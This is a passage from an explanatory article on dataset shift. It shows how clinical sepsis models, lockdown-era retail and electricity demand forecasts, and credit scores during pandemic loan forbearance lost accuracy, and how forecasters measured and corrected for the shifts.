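| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
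| Dascena's inputs, network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The network with Epic's inputs ended up predicting little better than chance. In October 2015 the hospital had switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10). Type 2 diabetes, for example, is 250.00 in ICD-9 and E11.9 in ICD-10. A program that searches a new record for 250.00 finds nothing, so it treats a patient with diabetes as one without it. This raises no error, because the search also finds nothing for patients who don't have diabetes.

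Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by refitting the models without the nine inputs that depended on the codes. The network's loss of AUC over the decade shrank from 0.204 to 0.045, so the coding change seems to account for almost four-fifths of the original loss. The logistic regression lost 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them, so the coding change explains none of its decline. This may be because the regression added a separate term for each diagnosis, while the network passed the diagnoses and demographic data through several layers, where losing some inputs can distort the effect of the others.

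The codes had contributed very little to the network's performance. When the team trained and tested it on a random mix of patients from all years, its AUC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. A developer relying on a random test set would have had a slight reason to keep the inputs that later reduced performance the most.

Part of the remaining decline probably came from changes in how staff worked. In later years they took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of an intensive care stay, and the average onset of sepsis rose from 9 hours to 12. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, which depends partly on when staff order cultures, so later sampling can delay the recorded onset even if patients fall ill at the same time. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's mergers and partnerships might have changed its mix of patients, and therefore its sampling practices.

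Epic and Dascena do not publish their formulas, so Yang and colleagues tested models they had built themselves from the published lists of inputs. They could not find every input in the Boston data. A hospital might also have retrained its model or translated the new codes into the old ones. The results show that a model with such inputs can fail in this way, but they are not evidence that either company's product did.

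### Other changes in how hospitals record data

Translating codes solves only part of the problem, because the two systems divide diseases differently. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time of the switch to ICD-10. The recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, too quickly for the change to reflect people's health.

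New software can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its CareVue data system with MetaVision, which stored the same measurements slightly differently. The model worked across both systems after its developers changed how they prepared the inputs.

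Payment rules can also change the labels. After US health authorities introduced new sepsis codes and a new payment system, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to code milder cases as sepsis. A model trained on billing codes, as version 1 of Epic's was, would therefore have been trained on a different definition of sepsis depending on the years its data came from.

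A more recent case involves a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses to predict hospitalization risk and decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. Its inputs include the patient's latest level of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that rises when tissue is damaged. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit, which shifted the measured levels. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's drift monitor detected the shift in mid-2023 and an investigation traced it to the kit. To measure the effect, the team ran the model on records from June 2023 to September 2024 with and without a correction. The paper warns that the same kind of change in a more important input could have altered patients' risk scores.

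## Demand forecasts in retail, energy and logistics during lockdowns

Shops, delivery services and electricity companies forecast demand because they have to plan before they know what customers will need. A supermarket orders stock days ahead, and a grid operator schedules power stations for the next day. When governments closed workplaces and told people to stay at home in spring 2020, many of these forecasts went wrong within days. The companies could detect the errors just as quickly because they record sales and electricity use almost immediately, whereas a hospital needs months to check a prediction of death within 180 days.

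### How a forecast follows recent sales

Most demand forecasts use recent sales, sales from the same week last year, the calendar, the price and the weather. Recent sales are a lagged input, meaning an earlier value of the quantity being forecast. In the first days of a lockdown, they are often the only input that reflects it. A sunny Tuesday in April 2020 looked the same in the calendar and weather data as many earlier ones, and the sales from April 2019 came from a normal spring.

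Exponential smoothing is one of the simplest ways to use recent sales. After each period it moves the forecast F part of the way towards the demand D that actually occurred:

F(t+1) = F(t) + 0.2 · [D(t) − F(t)].

In exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2, each new forecast corrects a fifth of the last error. Suppose demand for toilet paper has been steady at 100 packs a week and jumps to 300. After n weeks at the new level, the forecast is 300 − 200 · 0.8ⁿ, so it takes nine weeks to come within 10% of 300.

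| Weeks since the jump | Forecast if demand stays at 300 | Forecast if demand returns to 100 after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 172 | 172 |
| 4 | 218 | 218 |
| 6 | 248 | 176 |
| 9 | 273 | 139 |
| 16 | 294 | 108 |

The right-hand column shows how a short surge causes two errors. During the four weeks of high demand, the forecasts fall short by a total of 590 packs, so the shop under-orders. When demand returns to 100, the forecast is still 218 and takes another 12 weeks to come within 10% of the true level. Those later forecasts are too high by the same total, which leads the shop to over-order.

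Both errors end sooner with a larger weight. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the forecast comes within 10% of 300 after three weeks. But the forecast also follows random ups and downs more closely, so when sales vary randomly around a steady level, its typical error is about 10% larger. A company that tunes the weight on several calm years will therefore choose a small one.

A model that bases its forecast on demand in the same week a year earlier is wrong again 12 months later, when the surge of March 2020 becomes an input to the forecast for March 2021.

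### Sales when the shelf is empty

The example assumes that the shop can see the demand of 300, but a shop records sales, and it cannot sell more than it has:

sales = min(demand, stock).

If the shop stocks 20% more than its forecast, it has 120 packs in the first week of the surge and sells all of them. The formula uses those 120 sales as the demand and raises the forecast to only 104. The next week the shop stocks 125 packs and sells out again, and the pattern repeats. The forecast takes 26 weeks to come within 10% of the true demand, instead of nine.

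If the supplier also runs short and delivers only 50 packs a week, the shop sells 50 and the forecast falls. After four weeks the forecast is 70, although customers want three times as much as before the surge. The shop's records contain no sign of an error, because the forecast and sales have moved closer together.

When a product sells out, its sales record gives only a lower limit on demand, which statisticians call censored demand. If a retailer sold 120 packs in a week and also recorded that it ran out, it can fit its model to "at least 120" for that week, but it still won't know whether the true figure was 130 or 300. Sales of other products may mislead too, since some customers who find no toilet paper buy kitchen roll instead.

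### Retailers and a grocery delivery service

Shopping changed faster than a model that gives little weight to recent data could adjust. Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* reports that at the end of February 2020, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week to fill Amazon's ten most common searches in several countries, displacing phone cases, chargers and Lego. Some companies told Heaven that their automated systems were just about coping, with staff correcting them by hand when needed.

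Some retailers reportedly switched off automated forecasting, but the evidence is weak. The claim comes from Nikki Baird, an executive at the retail software company Aptos, whom Smith quotes in *Revisiting AI's role in retail*. Baird named no retailers and gave no figures.

Overruling a forecast could also be a mistake. Greg Buzek of the research firm IHL Group told Smith about an inventory system that recommended ordering 20 to 30 times the usual amount. One buyer thought this was wrong, cancelled the order, ran out of stock and lost the sales. Another let the order through. This is a single anecdote, again without names, but it shows why people may struggle to catch a model's absurd outputs in a crisis, when correct outputs can also look absurd.

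Instacart, which sends people to shops to collect customers' groceries, uses a model to estimate the chance that an item will be on a shop's shelf when the shopper arrives. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a measure of the model's performance fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. Vanian describes the measure loosely, as a metric for evaluating how many items shoppers find, so part of the fall may reflect emptier shelves as well as worse predictions. People often repeat the figures as the model's accuracy, which is more specific than Vanian's description.

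Instacart's engineers noticed the metric falling and shortened the training data from several weeks to at most ten days. They also recalculated the availability probabilities every hour instead of every three hours. Recalculating more often brings in the latest inputs, but the model still uses the old relation between inputs and availability until someone refits it on recent data. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%.

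Instacart's order volume had grown 500% in a year, according to the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. Instacart says the share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock rose sharply. The company brought in hundreds of thousands of new shoppers, who wasted time whenever the app sent them to find items that were out of stock.

Instacart also explains that its models respond slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations to adapt. In the meantime, staff can change the threshold that decides which items customers may order. Suppose the app offers every item with a predicted probability of at least 80% of being in stock, and shoppers now find only half of the items near that threshold. If they still find 80% of the items that the model scores at 95%, raising the threshold to 95% means that shoppers again find 80% of the items at the threshold.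 However, customers then have fewer items to choose from, and many of the removed items are actually on the shelf.

### Electricity forecasts in the United States

Grids can store little electricity, so operators must match generation to demand from minute to minute. They schedule power stations they do not need if the day-ahead forecast is too high, and have to find more power at short notice if it is too low.

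Lockdowns changed how much electricity people used and when they used it. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) compared forecasts with actual demand in March and April. Three large grid operators, MISO in the central states, PJM further east and NYISO in New York, forecast too much demand at 6 a.m. Their forecasts still included the usual steep rise towards the morning peak, but many people no longer had to leave for work.

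At first, grid operators could not easily tell how much of the fall in demand came from the pandemic, because mild spring weather also reduces demand. Chris Pilong, a planning director at PJM, told a committee on 26 March that staff could not attribute the recent reductions to coronavirus measures without further analysis.

Operators separated the two causes with a backcast, which applies an old model to weather that has already happened. NYISO (2020) fitted its models to data up to February and then gave them the actual weather of later days. The result estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic:

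pandemic effect = actual demand − backcast.

For this purpose, NYISO needed a model that had not adapted. In a similar comparison for Texas, demand between 6 and 10 a.m. in April was 6 to 10% below the backcast, according to *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*. The gap in weekly energy use later shrank to less than 1%.

The poor forecasts do not seem to have endangered supply in California. CAISO (2020), the state's grid operator, reported that the stay-at-home order had no effect on reliability, and it continued to adjust its models as conditions changed. Cook (2020) reported in *MISO Deepens Insights into Pandemic Impact* that MISO's forecasts were gradually improving by early April.

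### Adaptive models in the French lockdown

The clearest measurements come from France. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from a generalized additive model (GAM), the main type of forecasting model at their employer, the electricity company EDF. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input:

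y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + ε.

The model forecast electricity demand from inputs that included the temperature, the weekday, the time of year, and demand one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted it to data from January 2012 to August 2019. Its mean absolute percentage error (the average of |actual − forecast| / actual) rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the lockdown's first month, and experts had to correct such forecasts by hand.

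Yesterday's load was already an input, so one might expect the model to correct itself after a day. An invented example shows why it may not. Let

forecast = 12 + 0.6 · (load yesterday) + 0.2 · (load a week ago),

in gigawatts. At a steady load of 60, the forecast is 12 + 36 + 12 = 60, which is right. If the load drops to 50 and stays there, the forecast is 60 on the first day, 54 for the next six days, and 52 from then on. It remains 4% too high until someone changes the numbers in the formula. Exponential smoothing eventually reaches any new level because its weights add up to 1, but here the weights on past load add up to 0.8, and the constant of 12 still describes the old normal.

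Another problem with the French model was that its weights depended on the weekday. Demand normally climbs on Monday after a quiet Sunday, so the model gave the previous day's load a high weight on Mondays. During the lockdown, every day resembled a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues refitted the weights to lockdown data, the weights for working days fell, especially Monday's, and Saturday's rose.

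Their most successful single method used a Kalman filter, a procedure that updates a model after each new observation. It keeps the shapes of the GAM's curves but multiplies each curve by a factor θ that can change over time:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + K(t) · [y(t) − forecast(t)].

The gain K(t) has the same role as the 0.2 in exponential smoothing. The filter calculates it from how much the factors are likely to change between observations. In one version, the researchers specified a break at the start of the lockdown, which made the gain much larger for a while.

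| Method | Error, September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | Error, first month of lockdown | Error, mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, unchanged | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, factors assumed constant | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, factors change steadily | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Same, with a break at the lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM with weights refitted to lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
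| GAM adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of the methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The second row shows that simple updating can be too slow. A filter that assumes constant factors in effect refits them every day to all past data with equal weight. Its data included every lockdown day, but its error in the first month was almost the same as the unchanged model's because years of ordinary days outweighed a few weeks of lockdown.

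Obst and colleagues adjusted their French model before any French lockdown data existed. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so they measured how the model's weights had changed there, scaled the changes to French demand and applied them from the first day of the French lockdown. Over the first two days, the root-mean-square error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unchanged generalized additive model and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break. The adjustment later made the forecasts worse because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

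The Saturday model was poor in every period, but adding it to the combined forecast reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. The other models overestimated demand and the Saturday model underestimated it, so their errors partly cancelled. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) similarly proposed using weekend data from before New York's stay-at-home order to imitate demand after it.

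The French test makes the adaptive methods look better than they would have in use. The researchers gave every model the actual temperature instead of a weather forecast, and they chose their methods knowing that a break had occurred and when. An operator in March 2020 also knew the date, because the government announced it, but many other shifts are not announced. Even with these advantages, the mix's error in the first month was twice its normal level.

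### A forecasting competition in early 2021

A competition described in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) tested the methods in conditions closer to real use. Teams forecast the hourly demand of an unnamed city for 30 days in January and February 2021, using data from March 2017 onwards. Each forecast covered a full day and used data up to 8 a.m. the day before. After submitting each one, the teams received another day of actual demand.

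The organisers compared the entries with a simple rule that repeats the demand of the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Of the 239 people or teams that registered, 20 finished, and only nine clearly beat the rule. The rule's average error was 15.5 megawatts and the winners' was 10.8, according to the leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. These errors were roughly 1.4% and 1% of the city's average demand of about 1,100 megawatts.

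De Vilmarest and Goude, from the French study, won the competition. Their paper, *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021), compares models that kept the formula fitted to pre-2020 data with versions updated by a Kalman filter. The table gives average errors in megawatts. All the forecasts include a correction based on errors in the latest 24 available hours, so even those with fixed formulas used some recent data.

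| Type of model | Fixed formula, January–February 2020 | Fixed formula, competition in 2021 | Updated formula, competition in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (past demand only) | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| GAM | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Small neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Before the pandemic, the autoregressive model was the least accurate of the four and the GAM was the most accurate. A year later, the ranking of the fixed formulas had nearly reversed. The autoregressive model does not use weather or calendar data, which makes it less accurate in normal times but also meant that less of it was out of date in 2021. Its error almost halved without any change to the formula, so the 2021 period was probably easier to forecast. That makes the larger errors of the fixed GAM and linear regression stronger evidence that they were out of date.

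Updating worked best when it combined recent data with the weather and weekday patterns learned from older data. Frequent retraining alone helped less. De Vilmarest and Goude retrained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, every day on all past data, but its error was still 15.0 megawatts, barely better than that of the organisers' simple rule.

Building the break into the filter also had mixed effects by then. One version assumed constant factors apart from a single reset on 1 March 2020. In the competition it raised the GAM's error from 22.7 to 28.4 and the neural network's from 16.7 to 35.4, although a similar version had done well in the French lockdown. A likely reason is that the filter adapted quickly to the first lockdown and then went back to changing slowly, so spring 2020 still influenced it the following winter.

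*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes the third-place entry, which took a different approach. Ziel fitted each model to eight periods of past data, from the latest 28 days to the latest 1,123, and shifted weight towards whichever forecasts had recently been accurate. The short periods follow recent changes, while the long ones contain rare events and yearly patterns. Neural networks and boosted trees did not improve the result, perhaps because the main patterns were simple enough for linear models to capture.

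The winners also changed their method by hand during the competition. On one day they used only the model that had performed best in the previous week, and on others they added or removed a second way of combining the forecasts. They later calculated that their error would have been 10.5 megawatts instead of 10.8 if they had kept the first version. The difference is small and comes from only 30 days, but it suggests that a week of results is not enough for choosing a model. In France a year earlier, manual corrections had been necessary because the standard model could not adapt quickly.

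### How quickly the outcomes arrived

Electricity forecasters had the best data for recovery. Except in a blackout, the grid supplies all the electricity demanded and meters record it within a day, so the figures are not censored. The French model's error was visible on the first day of the lockdown. Changing the formula took longer, and the best adaptive methods did not come close to their normal accuracy until the second month.

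Instacart also learned the outcome quickly, when a shopper marked an item as found or missing. But its observations were spread over millions of items in tens of thousands of shops, so it had few recent observations of any particular item in a particular shop. In June, its metric was still eight points below the old level. A shop that forecasts its own sales gets the figures every evening, but if a shelf is empty at noon, the shop never learns what customers would have bought from it that afternoon.

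How well forecasts adapted depended on the model's design as well as how quickly data arrived. *Forecasting admissions in psychiatric hospitals before and during Covid-19* found little difference between types of forecast before the pandemic. Once it began, weekly time-series models adjusted faster than monthly or yearly ones, and faster than machine-learning models, which relied on many older observations.

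### The pandemic as past data

Forecasters then had to decide what to do with the 2020 records. Baird told Smith that a system might learn from them that everybody shuts down in March and that shops should stock up on toilet paper. RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast* reports that PJM tried to keep the pandemic out of its near-term forecasting algorithm's modelling. Lockdown data can be the best guide to the next day and a poor guide to the same month a year later, which may reconcile PJM's approach with the competition, in which every successful team relied on recent data.

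For its long-term forecast, PJM (2020) considered leaving out the affected demand data or adding model inputs to account for the pandemic's effect. Leaving out the data assumes that old habits will return. In the competition's city, they had not fully returned by early 2021, when Ziel noticed that demand at peak hours was still lower than in previous years.

Forecasters can add an input that is 1 during a lockdown and 0 otherwise, which lets the model attribute the fall in demand to the lockdown instead of to April or mild weather. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, a 2026 benchmark of machine-learning models, still includes COVID-19 indicators alongside weather and the calendar. In data from French substations, however, demand changed strongly only during the first of three lockdowns, and *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating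 adaptive models* treats the other two as normal periods. A single input for all three would correct too little for the first and too much for the others.

Cancellations at Instacart rose again during later, smaller shocks, including floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons. The company now sets separate availability thresholds for different retailers, places and product categories, so staff can respond to a local shortage without retraining the model.

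## Credit models when relief programs hid missed payments

A lender usually waits a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, whereas an electricity company can check its forecast the next day. In 2020 and 2021, the answer lenders got was often misleading. Relief programs in the United States let more than 70 million people postpone loan payments, and many of their credit files still showed every account as up to date. These programs affected the inputs to credit models, the link between unemployment and default, and the labels used to fit later models.

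### From a credit file to an expected loss

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. In the US, its inputs come from credit files, which companies called credit bureaus compile from lenders' monthly reports. A file lists each account with its balance, limit, age and any missed payments. Income is not an input, so a person who loses a job keeps the same score until they miss a payment or run up a balance.

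Developers fit a formula for p, the probability of default, to past files and convert the result to points. On an invented but typical scale,

score = 500 + 58 · ln((1 − p)/p),

so each doubling of the odds of repayment adds about 40 points. A borrower with a 5% chance of default scores 671, and one with a 2% chance scores 726. A lender's own default model usually adds the applicant's income and the terms of the loan.

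Developers also have to decide what counts as a default, and they often choose a payment at least 90 days late. FICO, whose scores most large US lenders use, checks its scores this way (FICO, 2026). For example, it takes people's scores from April 2025 and counts the accounts that became 90 days late between May 2025 and April 2026.

*Comment*, a reply to the statistician David Hand about progress in credit scoring, lists further delays. A lender needs enough applications to cover all seasons, then time to prepare the data, build the model and install it. If it collects applications throughout 2021 and follows each loan for a year, it gets the last labels at the end of 2022 and puts the model into use in 2023.

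Lenders turn the probability into money with

expected loss = probability of default × exposure × loss given default,

where exposure is the amount owed and loss given default is the share of it that the lender fails to recover. The result helps to set interest rates and the money a bank holds against bad loans, so both depend on calibration as well as ranking.

### Missed payments reported as paid

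The CARES Act, the relief law that Congress passed in March 2020, changed what lenders report to credit bureaus. Section 4021 applies when a lender grants an "accommodation", such as forbearance, which pauses or reduces payments. If the borrower keeps to the agreement, the lender must "report the credit obligation or account as current" (quoted in BCLP's *U.S. COVID-19*, 2020). The National Consumer Law Center explains that this covers accounts that were current when the lender agreed to the relief. An account that was already delinquent keeps that status. According to Hunton's *CARES Act Imposes New Rules for Credit Reporting Under FCRA*, the rule applied retroactively to accommodations made from 31 January 2020.

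In *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used credit bureau data to follow more than 20 million consumers. They estimate that between March 2020 and May 2021, loans worth $2.3 trillion entered forbearance and borrowers missed $86 billion of payments. Mortgages made up $1.4 trillion of the loans and student debt made up $655 billion. The pause on federal student loans was automatic, but mortgage borrowers had to ask for relief, and more than 90% of those eligible under the CARES Act did not ask.

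Average FICO scores rose by eight points in the first year of the pandemic and have drifted down since 2023.

| April of | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average FICO score | 706 | 708 | 716 | 716 | 718 | 717 | 715 | 714 |

Scores rose more among people who had stopped paying. *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, used a different score, from the credit bureau Equifax. Between March 2020 and March 2021, mortgage borrowers who took forbearance gained 14 points on average, while those who never did gained 7. Subprime borrowers, with scores below 620, gained 57. Each month of forbearance added another on-time payment to the file, which helps most when the file already contains missed ones. Subprime borrowers would have gained some of the 57 points without forbearance,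 because unusually low scores tend to rise as missed payments age.

An invented example shows the effect on a lender. Of 100 borrowers with a spotless 12-month record, 2 used to default in the following year. Now 15 of the 100 have a spotless record only because they were in forbearance, and 20% of those 15 default once it ends. The rate for the whole group becomes

0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.7%.

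This is concept drift, because the same input now corresponds to more than twice the risk. A lender could tell the two kinds of borrower apart only with other information, such as a bank statement or a forbearance code in the file.

Hidden missed payments explain only part of the rise in scores. About 13% of mortgage borrowers took forbearance, so their additional 7 points raised the average for all mortgage borrowers by only about one. Forbearance protected scores more than that figure suggests, since many of these borrowers would have lost points without it. But borrowers' finances also improved. FICO's Ethan Dornhelm told Fortune (2021) that people were missing fewer payments and owed less on their cards. Liberty Street Economics' *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021) found that borrowers in forbearance tended to pay down other debts. Average scores also stayed near their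 peak in 2022 and 2023, after most borrowers in forbearance had left it.

Credit scores also still partly reflected people's finances. In a survey by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, fewer people had trouble paying a bill in the first months of the pandemic than a year earlier. CFPB's *Changes in consumer financial status during the early months of the pandemic* adds that people whose income or savings had fallen were more likely than others to see their scores drop. The credit bureau TransUnion found that 58% of borrowers in relief programs in 2020 gained points that year, so about two in five did not, according to National Mortgage News' *Credit scores rose for consumers who dealt with COVID hardships*.

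Lenders acted on the higher scores. The Philadelphia Fed found that people with low scores gained most, and that many of those who moved into a better risk category got higher card limits and easier access to mortgages.

### Unemployment without defaults

To estimate losses across a whole portfolio, banks often use models with economic inputs. A simple version is

logit(default rate) = a + b · unemployment + c · house prices.

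The coefficient b is estimated from past recessions, when people who lost their jobs lost much of their income but still owed their payments. In the second quarter of 2020, US unemployment reached almost 15%, and a model of this kind predicted a surge in defaults.

Cherry and colleagues estimated mortgage delinquency from local economic conditions and borrowers' credit records, based on how these had been related in the past. The predicted rate peaked at 6.8%, while the actual rate averaged below 2%. There were between 1.5 and 2.5 million fewer defaults than expected.

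Unemployment benefits and stimulus payments replaced lost income, while forbearance suspended loan payments. To isolate the effect of forbearance, Cherry and colleagues compared mortgages just above and just below the size limit for government backing. Only government-backed mortgages qualified for mandatory relief. Loans just below the limit had a forbearance rate 1.6 percentage points higher and a rate of missing defaults 0.7 points higher. That is roughly one missing default for every two loans in forbearance, about the same ratio as nationally. The comparison is persuasive because borrowers on either side of the limit had similar loans, but it covers only large mortgages.

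Overestimating losses immediately lowers a bank's reported profit, because accounting rules make the bank set aside provisions for losses it expects. On $1 billion of mortgages with an assumed loss given default of 25%, a bank sets aside $17 million if it predicts a default rate of 6.8%, but $5 million if it predicts 2%. When the extra defaults do not occur, it releases the other $12 million, which raises its reported profit although its lending has not changed.

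Most of the missing mortgage defaults seem to have been avoided, rather than just postponed until forbearance ended. In March 2021, more than 70% of mortgage borrowers still in forbearance were making no payments. Liberty Street Economics calculated that if all of them defaulted when relief ended, the share of mortgage borrowers at least 90 days late would rise from 0.9% to about 3.8%. No increase close to that size followed. Bloomberg's *US Household Delinquencies Rise Slightly, NY Fed Report Shows* puts the share of mortgage balances more than 90 days overdue at 1.13% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since early 2018. High house prices helped, since borrowers who could not resume payments could sell. The models were wrong because nothing in them represented the relief.

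### A survey of British banks

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. It surveyed 32 banks, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that about 35% of the banks said their models performed worse. They think the likely causes were large economic movements, including higher unemployment and mortgage forbearance, and say that traditional models also needed recalibrating.

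That is about 11 banks, and the survey recorded only whether an effect was small or large. It also covered every use of machine learning, including customer service and the detection of money laundering. Timing matters even more for credit models, because five months after the first British lockdown, a bank could see that its inputs had changed but could not have known how many of its new borrowers would default within a year. Some of the remaining banks may have had failing credit models but not yet had the default data to show it.

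The Bank of England concluded in *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* that banks needed to monitor models more continuously than one-off validation allows. None of the banks had become less interested in machine learning, and half considered it more important than before.

### Default rates that were too low to learn from

A lender that refits its model on loans from 2020 and 2021 takes their default rate as a guide to the future. Suppose that 5% of borrowers would default in ordinary conditions, but only 2% did so on record during the relief. On $10 million of loans with a loss given default of 60%, the expected loss comes out as

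0.02 × $10 million × 0.60 = $120,000

instead of

0.05 × $10 million × 0.60 = $300,000.

An interest rate that covers the smaller figure leaves the lender $180,000 short.

The error also changes who gets a loan. If relief cut every borrower's odds of default in the same proportion, a refitted logistic regression would keep its weights and lower only its constant, by about 0.95. A borrower whose true risk is 10% would then be estimated at 4.1%. A lender that accepts anyone with an estimated risk below 5% would lend to people with a true risk of up to 12%, and the model's AUC would not change.

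Relief was uneven. Nearly 30% of mortgage borrowers with low scores entered forbearance, more than twice the overall rate. For example, if 10% of borrowers with low scores and 1% of those with high scores would default without relief, and relief removes 60% of defaults in the low group and 20% in the high group, the recorded rates are 4% and 0.8%. The low group is ten times as risky without relief, but a model trained on these records would estimate that it is five times as risky, so the model's weights would be wrong as well as its constant.

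The remedy depends on whether forbearance delayed defaults or prevented them. If it delayed them, the lender can correct the labels by following the same loans for longer. If it prevented them, the labels for 2020 and 2021 are already accurate, but they understate the risk of lending without relief. The mortgage figures suggest that prevention was more common, so waiting would not have changed most of the affected labels. The lender would have to use loans from other years or include the relief as an input.

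Recorded default rates on some loans fell modestly or not at all. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) labels a loan as a default if it ever becomes at least 90 days late, and cautions that forbearance changed what this label measures. The default rate was between 0.83% and 0.89% in the years used to develop the paper's models, 0.68% for loans made in 2020, and 1.00% for loans made in 2021. Forbearance and similar codes appeared in 7.2% of the payment histories of loans from the first quarter of 2020, but in only about 0.5% of those from 2021. A lender that has these codes can find the affected loans and check how much they matter.

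The choice of months matters more for riskier loans. In FICO's data, the share of mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) that were 30 days late rose from 1.3% in April 2021 to 3.3% five years later. The share for conventional mortgages rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. Housing costs rose sharply over the same period, so the low starting point explains only part of the increase.

### How well scores went on ranking borrowers

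There is good evidence that FICO scores kept ranking borrowers correctly by risk even when default rates changed. In FICO's data on car loans from 2008 to 2026, roughly a quarter of accounts in the lowest band, below 580, became 90 days late within a year of scoring. The share was 7 or 8% for scores of 580 to 619, about 1% for 680 to 739, and 0.1% for 800 and above. When delinquency on car loans rose in the latest year, nearly all of the increase came from the lowest band. A lender could have kept using the score to choose between applicants while recalculating the expected loss at each level.

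This evidence has limits. FICO sells the score, and a score can rank people much less accurately within and between neighbouring wide bands before the order of the bands changes. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* offers a finer measure. On loans from 2020 and 2021, a model that learned from payment histories and economic data had an AUC 0.004 to 0.005 higher than the paper's baseline. On another group of loans, payment-history features without economic data made the ranking slightly worse, and adding economic data only slightly more than offset the loss. These differences are tiny compared with the 47% rise in the default rate from the 2020 loans to the 2021 loans. But they compare models with one another, so they do not establish that any of the models ranked borrowers as well as before the pandemic.

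*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) compared a deep-learning model with a conventional credit score and found signs that the score ranked borrowers less well during the 2007–2009 recession. At the height of that recession, defaults were also somewhat higher than the deep-learning model predicted. In 2020, relief programs may have protected the scores' ranking accuracy by preventing many of the defaults that payment histories could not have predicted.

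Relief programs changed which debts borrowers seemed to prioritize. FICO ranks types of loan by looking at people who hold two of them and counting which one they more often let fall 90 days behind. Student loans ranked last of five types in 2015–2017, second in 2020–2022, when most borrowers had no payments to miss, and last again in 2024–2026. A model fitted to 2020–2022 data would have overestimated the priority borrowers give student loans, putting it close to that of mortgages.

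### Cards opened during the pandemic

Credit card delinquencies rose in the years after the relief ended, partly because of cards opened during the pandemic. New York Fed researchers quoted by Bloomberg in November 2026 say that card issuance rose during the pandemic among people with lower incomes and credit scores. Delinquency on those cards is now declining, and the researchers think the earlier rise may prove "more of a pandemic-era echo than a permanent feature."

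Faulty models could produce this pattern. Inflated scores would qualify more people, and default rates learned from 2020 would make lending to them look profitable. But a lender with a perfectly accurate model would also see more delinquencies if it chose to accept riskier customers, and higher prices strained household budgets after 2021. A useful test would compare people who had the same score in 2019 and 2021. If the later group defaulted more often, the score had become a less reliable measure of risk, or conditions had worsened after the loans were made. Bloomberg's account does not include that comparison or separate lenders that use machine learning from the rest, so it cannot show whether machine-learning models did better or worse.

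Lenders have since become more selective in at least one market, personal loans. FICO reports that borrowers with scores below 600 received 29.9% of new personal loans in April 2019 and 21.4% in April 2026. Delinquency on personal loans is steady, partly because a smaller share goes to borrowers with low scores, so the steady rate is weak evidence that lenders' models are well calibrated.

### Student loans return to credit files

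Relief programs hid missed payments on student loans for longer than on other debts. Borrowers had no payments due from March 2020, and after payments resumed, an "on-ramp" period shielded those who missed them. Credit bureaus did not receive reports of delinquent student loans again until January 2025. For nearly five years, therefore, an up-to-date student loan in a credit file told lenders almost nothing about whether the borrower could pay, though they used those files to approve credit cards, car loans and mortgages.

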